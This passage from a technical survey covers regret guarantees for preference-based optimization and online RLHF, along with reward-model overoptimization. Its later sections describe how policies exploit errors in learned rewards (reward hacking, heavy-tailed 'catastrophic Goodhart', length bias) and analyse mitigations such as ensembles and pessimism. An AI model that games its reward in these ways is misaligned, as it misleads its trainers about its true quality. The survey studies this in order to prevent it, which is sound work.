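3. Drop every point x for which some surviving x′ has U(x, x′) < 1/2.

Choosing pairs this way keeps γ_T out of the width, as it did for RGP-PE. For a finite set of options, the regret is of order √(γ_T·T), up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the exponents of T for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, using the newer bound on γ_T.

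| Number of settings d | POP-BO | MaxMinLCB | MR-LPF | Lower bound with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.786 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 5 | 1.125 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Comparisons can match scores because, when two options are nearly equal, comparing them once is about as informative as measuring their difference with noise variance 4. This changes the constant in the regret bound but not the rate. Kayal and colleagues describe the match with the lower bound as informal because that bound assumes Gaussian noise, while the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise.

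### Experiments

Xu and colleagues compared POP-BO with three heuristic methods on seven standard test functions. After 30 comparisons, POP-BO's recommendation had the smallest average shortfall on six of them. On functions drawn from a GP, a rule called qEUBO recommended slightly better points than POP-BO did by default, but qEUBO's cumulative regret was more than 2.5 times as high.

Pásztor and colleagues ran six selection rules for 2,000 rounds on eight problems, all with the same confidence sets. MaxMinLCB had the lowest average regret on four problems, including restaurant recommendation from Yelp reviews. MultiSBM, which selects pairs as POP-BO does, had the lowest or joint lowest on three, all relatively smooth functions.

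Kayal and colleagues found that MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on every function they tried and on the Yelp data. Its regret stayed high during the early rounds and dropped sharply whenever a round ended and the algorithm discarded poor options.

We can learn little about real tasters from this evidence. Xu and colleagues generated their answers from the Bradley–Terry model, and the Yelp tests used star ratings as utilities, with missing ratings filled in by estimates.

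### The curvature factor

When one syrup is much better than another, the taster almost always prefers it, and her answers barely depend on how much better it is. The slope of the logistic function, s(u)(1 − s(u)), measures how strongly they depend on it. The slope also equals the statistical information in one comparison, so the standard error of an estimated difference after n comparisons is about 1/√(n × slope).

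| Difference in utility | Better option wins | Slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1/4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1/9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1/150 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1/22,000 | 88,100 |

The curvature factor κ is the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs. If utilities range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000, and κ² in the bound for MaxMinLCB is about 485 million.

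The chemist only needs to know that a poor temperature loses, not how badly, and a few losses in a row are enough to show that. MR-LPF uses this to narrow the search to options with similar utility. After the first round, its width uses 6 in place of κ, which is valid if no two remaining options differ in utility by more than about 1.3. But the first round still uses κ and has only about √T comparisons, so the theorem holds only when T exceeds a constant. The stated widths suggest that this constant is of order κ⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ in this example.

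Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, confine κ to a separate term in the regret bound. Their algorithm, GINOP, chooses the pair that maximizes

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where f̂ is the best-fitting utility and ω is the largest disagreement among plausible functions about the difference between x and x′. Since ω(x, x) = 0, the rule favours comparisons between distinct options while it is still uncertain. The regret of a round is at most ω(x_t, x_t′).

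The analysis weights each error by the slope at the pair that produced it. As the search improves, both points approach x\*, where the slope is 1/4. For utilities that are linear in d features, the regret is of order

d√T + κd³,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the known lower bound for comparisons, whereas earlier bounds were of order κd√T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct rewards.

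That conclusion applies to very long searches. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the second term is 22 million, ignoring constants. The new bound is tighter than the earlier ones after about 10,000 rounds, but its first term doesn't exceed its second until about 5 × 10¹² rounds.

For kernels, the conclusion is weaker. Substituting γ_T for the two complexity measures in the theorem gives γ_T·√T + κγ_T³. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the second term grows more slowly than the first when tuning one setting, but faster when tuning two or more. One of the theorem's complexity measures also uses a noise variance that shrinks like 1/T², which makes it even larger for Matérn kernels.

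In a test with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, Ben Yahmed and colleagues found that GINOP had lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB and performed about as well as MR-LPF. GINOP also beat two neural dueling bandits by Verma and colleagues, which use a wide network to predict the utilities. The regret bound for those bandits is of order κ·d̃·√T, which keeps the full curvature factor κ. Here d̃ is the effective dimension from the analysis of NeuralUCB.

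### When answers do not fit the model

All these theorems still need a known kernel and a norm bound. They also assume that the link between utility and answers is known, that one utility function explains every answer, and that answers are independent given the pairs.

Suppose the taster answers at random 10% of the time. If A's utility is 3 higher than B's and B's is 3 higher than C's, she prefers A to B and B to C 90.7% of the time each, and A to C 94.8% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures correspond to utility differences of 2.3, 2.3 and 2.9. The first two add up to 4.6, not 2.9, so no utility function fits all three comparisons. More data would not remove this error. Pásztor and colleagues note that their method extends to other increasing link functions with s(u) + s(−u) = 1, but the chemist still has to know which one applies.

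The surrogate becomes overconfident when the taster's answers aren't independent. If she recognizes two equally good syrups and repeats her first verdict 15 times, the program calculates a standard error of 0.5, but it should be 2 because she has given only one independent answer. She may also have a fixed preference for the later sample, which random order would cancel. But if POP-BO relies on her memory of the previous syrup, the new one always comes second, so the order can't be randomized.

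A panel can violate the assumption of a single utility even if every member is consistent. Suppose three tasters rank the syrups A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and a randomly chosen taster answers each query. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three syrups the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. No syrup beats both of the others, so the x\* in the definition of regret doesn't exist.

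Dueling bandit algorithms can estimate every pairwise probability for a short list of options without assuming a utility. Xu and colleagues note that these algorithms' regret bounds can become infinite as the number of options grows. Another approach uses the Borda score, the probability that an option beats a randomly chosen opponent. This score exists even when preferences are cyclic, and each comparison with a random opponent measures it with noise. If the score lies in the RKHS, the problem reduces to ordinary Bayesian optimization. However, comparisons with random opponents keep adding regret, and the option with the highest score may not be the one that beats each of the others more than half the time. If A beats B and C 51% of the time each and B always beats C, then B has a Borda score of 0.66 and A only 0.51.

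A third possibility is to look for a lottery over options that wins at least half the time against any single option. Such a lottery exists for every finite set of options, by the minimax theorem. In the panel example, it picks each syrup with probability 1/3. All of the kernel algorithms described above search for a single best point, and their regret bounds do not cover cyclic preferences.

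## Regret guarantees for online reinforcement learning from human feedback

Regret bounds for reinforcement learning from human feedback cover online training, in which raters keep comparing new responses while the language model learns. Li and Yan (2025) write in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that most existing implementations collect the comparisons only once.

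### The online loop

Each round of online training has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives. The current policy writes one response, and a second policy writes another.
2. A rater says which response is better.
3. The program refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far, usually under the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The program updates the policy to raise the estimated reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

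Algorithms differ mainly in the second policy and in whether they favour responses with uncertain rewards. For one prompt, the value of a policy π is

J(π) = average over a drawn from π of [R(a) − (1/η)·ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))],

where R(a) is the true reward of response a. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref), which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A large η makes the penalty weak.

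### The policy that regret is measured against

The policy with the highest value has a simple formula. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(a)·e^(ηR(a)) over all responses, and define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(ηR(a)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives R(a) = (1/η)·[ln(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + ln Z]. Substituting this into J makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = (1/η)·ln Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π\*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π\*. The regret of a round, J(π\*) − J(π_t), is therefore KL(π_t‖π\*)/η, averaged over prompts.

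This benchmark, π\*, can differ greatly from the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose the reference policy answers a maths question correctly 1% of the time, and a correct answer has reward 1 and any other answer 0. At η = 1, π\* is correct only 2.7% of the time. A policy that is always correct has a regret of 3.62 per round because it is so far from the reference policy, while the reference policy itself has a regret of only 0.007. At η = 10, π\* is correct 99.6% of the time, and the always-correct policy has almost no regret.

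Developers usually choose a weak penalty. According to Li and Yan, the best value of 1/η for InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way, was 0.01 to 0.02, so η was 50 to 100.

### Optimistic methods

The first algorithms with guarantees were optimistic, like GP-UCB. In Xiong and colleagues' iterative preference learning, the main policy follows the estimated reward, while a second policy generates responses whose reward is as uncertain as possible relative to the main policy's. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), published by Xie and colleagues in 2024, adds an exploration term to the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the formula for π\* to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

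*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) reports regret of order √T for both methods. The first method's guarantee depends on a version of the eluder dimension, which, like γ_T, bounds the total squared uncertainty a search can encounter. The second method's guarantee depends on a coverage condition.

The bounds for XPO and two similar methods also contain factors that grow exponentially with η·r_max, where rewards lie between 0 and r_max. Li and Yan show that such factors can reflect real failures. One of the methods, VPO by Cen and colleagues, searches for a reward function that fits the comparisons and under which the best policy scores much higher than a fixed baseline. It then draws both responses from the resulting policy.

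Suppose there are three responses, A with reward 1 and B and C with reward 0, and the baseline usually generates A. If the first comparison is between B and C, the data contain nothing about A. VPO can then make the baseline look worst by assigning A a reward of 0 and B or C the maximum. The next policy generates A with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(η·r_max)), so it keeps comparing B with C, and the error persists. With η·r_max = 10, there is at least a 16% chance that regret stays at 0.5 or more per round for about 11,000 rounds after the first.

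GP-UCB avoids this problem because it tests the point whose value it is optimistic about. VPO is optimistic about the difference between new responses and the baseline, but it doesn't measure that difference. XPO can be understood as comparing each new response with one from the reference policy, which works in this example but fails in another. If the reference policy almost always writes very poor responses, every new response wins, and the comparisons don't show which of two good responses is better.

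Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the new policy with one from the previous policy, and are optimistic about the difference between those two policies. POP-BO pairs its points in the same way. With β = 1/η, the regret is of order

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

and all other quantities enter polynomially. The exponent is 0.667 at η = 1 and 0.505 at η = 50. If the reference policy favours a clearly worse response by a factor of κ, the bound grows by κ^β, which for κ = 10¹⁰ is only 1.6 at η = 50 but 10¹⁰ at η = 1.

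The theorem covers a single prompt with a finite number, A, of possible responses, and its bound contains a factor of A². For responses of a hundred words, A is roughly 10⁵⁰⁰, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a real language model unless feedback on one response also informs estimates for similar ones.

Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors makes a slower rate in T unavoidable. A later result limits where this can be true. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that the regret of an optimistic algorithm is at most of order η·d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension. This bound has no exponential factor in η, and if d grows like ln T, so does the bound, up to further logarithmic factors. The conjecture could still hold for the reward scale r_max, because comparisons between very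 unequal responses carry little information.

### Why the policy can explore without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an algorithm does not need optimism. Their algorithm inserts the current reward estimate into the formula for the optimal policy π\*, then samples one response from the resulting policy and the other from the reference policy. Its regret grows only like log T, multiplied by the eluder dimension and a factor exponential in η.

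This is surprising, because a chemist who always picks the temperature with the highest estimate can abandon the best one after an unlucky result. A policy of the form π_ref·e^(ηR)/Z can't abandon a response in this way. If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response's probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. An underestimated response therefore keeps appearing, and new comparisons can correct the estimate.

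Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension from the bound. Their main proof, which assumes that raters give noisy scores between 0 and 1, has three steps.

The first step shows that small errors in the reward estimate cause very little regret:

J(π\*) − J(π_t) ≤ η·S_t,

where S_t is the average squared error of the estimate under a policy between π_t and π\*. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with true rewards of 0.50 and 0.45, and the program estimates the second at 0.55. At η = 1, the policy writes the second response 51.2% of the time instead of 48.8%, for a regret of 0.00125. If the error is half as large, the regret is a quarter as large. Without the penalty, the program would always choose the second response and lose 0.05.

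The second step limits S_t. Wang and colleagues assume a finite list of N candidate reward functions, from which the program picks the one with the smallest squared error on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared errors under all the past policies add up to at most 72·ln(2NT³/δ). These errors are relevant to the next policy because no two policies of this form differ by more than a factor of e^(2η) in the probability of any response. Averaging over the t − 1 past rounds gives

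S_t ≤ 72·e^(2η)·ln(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).

The third step adds up the rounds. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T−1) is at most 1 + ln T, the total regret is of order

η·e^(2η)·ln T·ln(NT/δ).

The regret bound has the same order when the feedback is comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, the target is instead an equilibrium policy, the penalized version of the lottery that no single option beats. In this case, the e^(2η) in the bound for greedy sampling becomes e^(3η).

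Penalties other than KL also give fast rates. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of order (ln T)² for greedy sampling with any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The proof assumes that the preferences depend on p known features and that the available responses cover the feature space well. The bound contains a factor of p⁴, which is 10¹² for 1,000 features.

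### How the guarantee weakens with the penalty

The table uses the earlier maths question, which the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time. The third column shows how rare a correct answer can become if the program badly underestimates its reward.

| η | Correct answers under π\* | Correct answers appear on average at least once in | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 165 responses | 2.7 |
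| 1 | 2.7% | 272 responses | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 739 responses | 55 |
| 5 | 60% | 15,000 responses | 22,000 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.2 million responses | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | almost 100% | 5 × 10²³ responses | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

The guarantee is strongest when η is small, which is also when training is supposed to change the policy least. At η = 1, a program could satisfy the guarantee while answering almost every question wrongly. At η = 50, a value similar to InstructGPT's, the target policy is excellent, but the bound is far too large to be useful.

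The constants are also large. Always using the reference policy gives a regret of at most η/8 per round, and never more than 1. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 5%, the bound for greedy sampling improves on this only after about 3.9 million rounds at η = 1 and about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ rounds at η = 10.

The optimistic bound has the eluder dimension d in place of the greedy bound's e^(2η)·ln T. For a reward that is linear in p features, d is of order p·ln T, so the greedy bound is smaller when e^(2η) is below about p. With 1,000 features, η must be below about 3.5. The number of features also enters both bounds through ln N, because covering all linear functions finely enough takes a list with ln N of order p·ln T. It therefore appears once in the greedy bound and twice in the optimistic bound. When the penalty is very weak, the optimistic algorithm's guarantee becomes √(dT), up to logarithmic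 factors, and no longer depends on η.

Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran both algorithms for 5,000 rounds at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, but the optimistic algorithm did better once η was large enough.

In an earlier simulation with six responses and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism. The two results may differ because Wu and colleagues set the bonus by hand to modest values, and too large a bonus makes an optimistic algorithm explore more than it needs to. Both simulations are far smaller than any language model, so they illustrate the theory but provide little evidence about how the algorithms perform in practice.

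### What the guarantees assume

The true reward must be one of the candidate functions. Rewards must also stay within a known range, because the factor e^(2η) becomes e^(2η·r_max) when the range is r_max. A range of 1 is narrow for comparisons, because under the Bradley–Terry model the best response would then beat the worst only 73% of the time.

The reference policy must give every response a positive probability. A language model usually does, but the probability can be negligible. If a response has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, setting η = 10 can raise that to at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The program will never find that response, but missing it adds almost nothing to the regret, because π\* almost never generates it either.

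Raters must also keep providing comparisons. If they stop after n rounds, the factor 1/(t − 1) in the second step stays at 1/n, and the regret bound grows in proportion to T, as it did for the chemist's frozen data.

Finally, the answers must be honest, although random mistakes do limited harm if their rate is known. Wu, Thareja and colleagues study raters who protect their privacy by randomly reversing some of their answers. If the fraction q of reversed answers is known, n comparisons are about as informative as (1 − 2q)²·n honest ones. Reversing 10% of the answers leaves 64% of their value, and reversing 40% leaves 4%. Systematic errors, as before, become part of the learned reward.

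### When the reward lies outside the class

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. Let ζ be the largest error of the best candidate over all prompts and responses, the counterpart of ε in the earlier misspecification bounds. Their algorithm fits the reward by least squares to noisy scores, adds an uncertainty bonus plus ζ, and inserts the result into the formula for π\*. They state a regret bound of order

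η·[d·ln(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The error is squared because, as in the greedy proof, a small error in the reward shifts the policy only slightly. With ζ = 0.01 and η = 1, the second term totals 1 after 10,000 rounds, whereas Bogunovic and Krause's penalty for the same error, without a KL term, was 1,000.

The bound seems too good as stated. It requires the regularization parameter λ, which is part of the definition of d, to exceed a threshold, but sets no upper limit. As λ grows, both the uncertainty bonus and d shrink to zero. With ζ = 0, the bound would then be almost zero from the first round, before the program has any data. The usual confidence argument needs a bonus that grows with √λ, which changes the second term to η·d·Tζ². With η = 1, d = 100 and ζ = 0.01, that term is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. This is the square of the 0.1 per round in Bogunovic and Krause's penalty, so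 squaring still helps at η = 1, but at η = 10 the two penalties are equal.

The algorithm also needs to know ζ. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies with different guesses of ζ under a master algorithm, much as Bogunovic and Krause did, but their bounds don't include the extra regret from choosing among the copies. Their analysis doesn't cover comparisons.

### Exploration in language models

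The best evidence that online training needs fewer labels comes from a system that none of these theorems covers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma language models at Google DeepMind, updating the reward model and the policy as comparisons arrived. Their algorithm matched the performance of ordinary offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000.

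Exploration is only one possible reason for the tenfold saving. The reward model is a network that also estimates its uncertainty, and the algorithm uses these estimates to choose informative comparisons. But the algorithm also adds a small positive amount to every reward signal during training, and unlike the offline method, it collects comparisons on the current policy's own responses. A greedy online algorithm would also gain from using the current policy's responses, so testing the algorithm against offline training doesn't measure how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

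Asghari and colleagues also expect their algorithm to perform as well with a million labels as the offline method would with a billion. This extrapolation assumes that if their algorithm's label count grows 50-fold, the offline method's must grow about 5,000-fold to match its performance.

Other methods add an exploration bonus to a loss like DPO's. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most of them apply the same bonus to every task. The paper's method instead sets the bonus from the data collected so far, as GP-UCB does.

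## What fails when a policy is optimized against a learned reward model

In the usual pipeline, which Liu and colleagues call two-stage RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps. Unlike in the online methods of the previous section, raters never judge the responses the policy produces during this training, so nothing corrects the reward model's errors when the policy encounters them.

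### The assumptions, line by line

The regret proof for GP-UCB rests on five assumptions, and the usual pipeline breaks or weakens all of them.

| Assumption | Usual pipeline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Known kernel | A pretrained network supplies the features, and nobody has a norm bound for human preferences in terms of them | Nobody can calculate a valid width |
| Known noise level | The Bradley–Terry model fixes how often raters pick the worse response | The fit is overconfident if raters guess or share habits |
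| Valid width √β_t | The reward model gives a score but no σ, which amounts to a width of zero | The score of the best response can be too low |
| Exact maximization | PPO stops far short of the highest-scoring text | The policy exploits fewer errors |
| Honest answer from f at the chosen point | Raters judged earlier responses, not the optimized ones | Overestimates persist, and the regret bound grows in proportion to T |

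The fourth line works in the opposite direction from the others. Poor maximization adds to the regret when a search tests its choices, but without tests a weaker search is often safer, because the reward model is most likely to be wrong about the text it scores highest.

### The number of possible texts

There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. For a finite set of that size, the Bayesian width formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives √β = 147 at t = 100 and δ = 0.1, compared with 6.15 for 1,000 points. √β stays this small because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of points, but an interval of 147 standard deviations on each side is too wide to be very informative about a text unless σ is tiny there.

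The width actually needed is smaller, because the union bound counts errors at similar texts separately, even when the texts differ by only a comma. Suppose the prior is correct, the noise is normal, and the reward is linear in 4,096 features, the number Liu and colleagues list for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The error at any text x is then at most σ(x) times the length of a vector of 4,096 independent standard normal numbers. That length is about √4,096 = 64, so a width of 65 covers every text at once with probability 90%, however many texts there are.

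### One bad output in a thousand

Suppose 89.9% of the reference policy's outputs are ordinary, with true reward 0, and 10% are good, with true reward 1. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1% are worthless, with true reward 0, but the reward model gives them a score of 2. Substituting these scores into the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref·e^(ηR)/Z, gives the following averages.

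| η | KL divergence from reference | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.00 | 0.005 |

The reward model would look excellent if checked on the reference policy's outputs, with a mean squared error of 0.004 and a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward. Making the bad output a thousand times rarer only moves the peak from η = 3.4 to η = 6.9, because η acts through an exponential. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as the same kind of exponential tilting and notes that it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality.

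*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently small test error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow a policy to be optimal for the learned reward and still have high regret. Penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy does not remove this problem.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result, in which η and the mean squared error of the scores determine the gap between training on the learned reward and training on the true one. This resembles the bound η·S_t for greedy sampling. However, the paper assumes that reward models are right on average and leaves systematic errors like the one in the table for later work. In the greedy bound, S_t is the error under a policy between the optimal one and the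 trained one, and at η = 10 such a policy can produce the bad output far more often than the reference policy does.

Accuracy on comparisons can be misleading in the same way. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks responses correctly except that it reverses the order within the top half. It gets 75% of random comparisons right, which is good by the standards of real reward models. Picking the highest-scoring of three or four samples gives an average quality of 0.66. With 100 samples, the average drops to 0.51, barely better than picking one at random. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses errors of this form and finds that when a reward model is wrong about the best responses, the win rate can look acceptable near the reference policy and collapse further away.

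### Measurements of overoptimization

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models in two ways, by PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

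With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the true reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the true reward peaks at 100 samples, the curve predicts that the whole gain is gone at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

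Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores cannot produce this shape, because selecting for high scores would still always raise the true reward, only by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from short answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

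DPO and similar methods don't train a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. True performance doesn't always fall, though. Best-of-n sampling does no harm if the reward model's only error is a constant added to every score (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

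Two studies from 2026 repeat the experiment with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured how much the best choice of n improved the true reward on 128 new prompts. This improvement grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about equally well.

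Their theory explains why extra labels help so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if rewards are independent, they reveal nothing about any others. The best of 2M normal values is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This gives an upper limit on the gain of

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is here the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ when K is large. To avoid overoptimization, Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow only like ln(pM). In their experiments, they located the best n by looking at the true reward, which a developer with no new labels cannot do.

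In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and an untrained copy of each policy model served as the grader. The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even when each run was stopped at its peak, Qwen achieved only 8% and Haiku 39% of the improvement gained by training on the expert's own scores.

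### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A limit on the KL divergence also limits how much a policy can gain from errors, if large errors are rare enough. Suppose the reward model's errors on the reference policy's outputs are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average error under any policy with divergence K is then at most s√(2K), by the inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for true rewards. With s = 0.5 and K = 2, the reward model overestimates the policy's average reward by at most 1.

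The bound requires the average of e^(t·error) to be finite for every t, but this average is infinite if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for large x. A policy could match the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose outputs with errors above a million, which the reference policy produces with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Its average score would rise by at least about 1,000, while its KL divergence would be only 0.03. For normal errors with s = 1, a divergence that small allows an average error of at most 0.26. A stronger penalty only moves the policy toward rarer outputs with even larger errors.

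Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while achieving no more true quality than the reference policy. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", which is also the title of their 2024 paper. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality keeps rising as the penalty for diverging from the reference policy weakens. The errors of the reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed.

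Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines seen in experiments so far. Light tails alone don't prevent a decline, though. In the example with three kinds of output, no error exceeds 2, but the error occurs only on worthless outputs, so it isn't independent of quality. Clipping extreme scores would remove heavy tails but wouldn't fix that failure.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

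To get a σ, developers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in random seed. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human raters, who typically agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time.

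With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, there was no overoptimization when the policy was scored by the minimum across the reward models or by their mean with a variance penalty. The mean alone led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. The final true reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

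These are good results for a method that takes little compute, but it works only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation 1 and the errors of any two have correlation 0.9. The typical spread between members is then √(1 − 0.9) = 0.32, but the error of the five-member average has standard deviation 0.96. An interval of three reported standard deviations therefore spans only about one actual standard deviation. Training a thousand members would lower the error only to 0.95. If all of them make exactly the same mistake, the spread is zero, and so is the reported uncertainty.

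Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) tested how much reward models differ in their mistakes. They pretrained five language models of each size from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed on optimized outputs, most strongly when they came from different pretraining runs. In summarization and dialogue, two such models picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

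Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were therefore more robust than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. But some errors remained. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Every member had learned these preferences from the same data, so disagreement between members did not reveal the errors.

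Combining scores can also go wrong because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Each ensemble member's scores for a prompt may therefore include a different arbitrary constant, and taking the minimum may just select the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred on zero.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

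Pessimism helps here for the same reason it helped the chemist with her archive. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the reward model that best fits the comparison data can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the right responses.

In the three-output example, suppose the data contain 100 labels for the good output and none for the bad one. If each label is a noisy score, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25 as in the chemist's case, σ is 0.05 for the good output and 1 for the bad one. With √β = 3, the pessimistic scores are 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and 2 − 3 = −1, so the policy avoids the bad output. If σ instead comes from an ensemble whose members all extrapolate alike, with a spread of only 0.1 on the bad output, that output's pessimistic score is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and the policy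 chooses it.

Recent work mostly focuses on better estimates of σ. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-n sampling, with an uncertainty estimate designed to flag unusual responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing reward models that estimate uncertainty and studies how architecture and training affect the quality of those estimates.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the reward where value estimates in an ensemble disagree or where annotators do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and simulated robots. The annotators were synthetic, and Singha explicitly assumes that the size of the reward error is bounded by an increasing function of the reported uncertainty, which is close to assuming the confidence event. The experiments show that the penalty works when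 uncertainty tracks error, but not whether uncertainty tracks error for a language model.

### When averaging raises an uncertain score

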